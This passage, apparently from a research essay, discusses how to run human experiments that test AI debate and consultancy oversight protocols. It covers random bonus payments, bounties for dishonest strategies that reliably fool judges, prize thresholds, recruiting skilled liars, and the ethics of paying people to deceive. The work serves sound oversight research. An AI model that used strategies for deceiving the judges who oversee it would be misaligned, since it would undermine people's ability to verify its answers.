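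**Paying at random.** Researchers can also save money by drawing a few sessions at random and paying bonuses only for those, after telling everyone the odds. Fitzgerald recommends this, partly because insisting on full payment shuts out researchers with little money. He admits that most studies of the method have the usual flaw of comparing only average outcomes. In an oversight experiment, the method would also reduce only the bonuses, which would cost less than the wages. Suppose each person earns $20 for a one-hour session. Wages for 2,048 sessions would come to about $102,000. If half of the sessions offered a $20 bonus for a win, paying every winner would cost about $17,000, and paying one in ten would cost about $1,700.

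Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, instead combine data on real choices with hypothetical responses. Their method allows the hypothetical bias to differ between treatments, and can work even when the treatment varies little or not at all in the real choices. It suits questions people can answer about themselves, such as whether they would buy a product. It fits debate experiments less well, because a debater can't report how good a lie they would have found with $20 at stake.

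Offering one large prize for a strategy that reliably defeats the judge, instead of many small bonuses, directs participants to search for a weakness in the protocol. Barnes and colleagues planned a bounty of this kind. They would count a form of debate as successful if it held up against the hardest questions and "most devious dishonest debating strategies", and a single question on which one dishonest strategy reliably wins could be enough to show failure.

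The rules for awarding a prize have to make it unlikely that someone wins by luck. Suppose a hundred people each defend false answers in 20 debates, and judges are wrong 16% of the time, as in the 2023 experiment. If the prize goes to anyone who deceives the judge in at least 8 debates, there is a 59% chance that at least one ordinary debater will win it by luck. If the threshold is 10 debates, the chance is about 4%. The winner should also have to do it again on new questions, with judges who have not seen the strategy before.

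If someone wins a prize for breaking a protocol, that is strong evidence of a flaw, however unusual the winner is. If nobody wins, the strength of the evidence depends largely on who tried and for how long. A prize for breaking debate also doesn't measure debate's lead over consultancy. Consultancy would easily fail the same test, since an ordinary dishonest consultant with a 40% success rate has about a one-in-four chance of deceiving at least 10 of 20 judges. To compare the protocols, researchers could teach the winning strategies to other people and measure how much judges' accuracy falls under each protocol. Detecting a 20-point fall takes about a quarter as many sessions as detecting a 10-point fall.

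Experiments could recruit skilled deceivers, such as trial lawyers, experienced poker players or the best performers from earlier rounds, who have skills that a bonus can't give ordinary participants in an afternoon. Their skill would also make the effects larger and easier to measure. The experiment would then test how each protocol holds up against strong liars rather than how money changes ordinary ones. That is a slightly different question, but arguably a better one for judging a safety method. The honest side needs equally skilled people, or the experiment will measure the mismatch in skill, and the same people should argue in both protocols.

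### Paying people to deceive

All of these tests pay people for misleading someone. This is easier to defend than it sounds if the judge has agreed to it, knows that some speakers will argue for false answers, and learns the truth afterwards. Believing for an hour that Pashkov wanted to make trouble for the Americans does the judge no harm.

The judge's pay is harder to set. If judges lose money on wrong verdicts, a successful liar costs them money, and Gneezy's experiments suggest that many people would hold back from lying for that reason. Researchers could pay judges for accuracy out of a separate fund and make up any shortfall at the end, but announcing this in advance would give judges less reason to be careful. A guaranteed wage with a modest bonus for correct verdicts is a reasonable compromise, and researchers should tell dishonest speakers that the judge's wage is safe.

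Large prizes may also draw people into a role they find distasteful. Participants should be able to refuse to argue for a false answer, or stop halfway, without losing their basic pay.

The choice of topic also matters. A trick for misquoting a science-fiction story has little use elsewhere, but a contest to write the most convincing false medical advice would produce material that could hurt people outside the experiment. Researchers who need realistic topics can keep the winning arguments private and describe the strategy in general terms. That protects the public but makes it harder for others to check that the strategy works.
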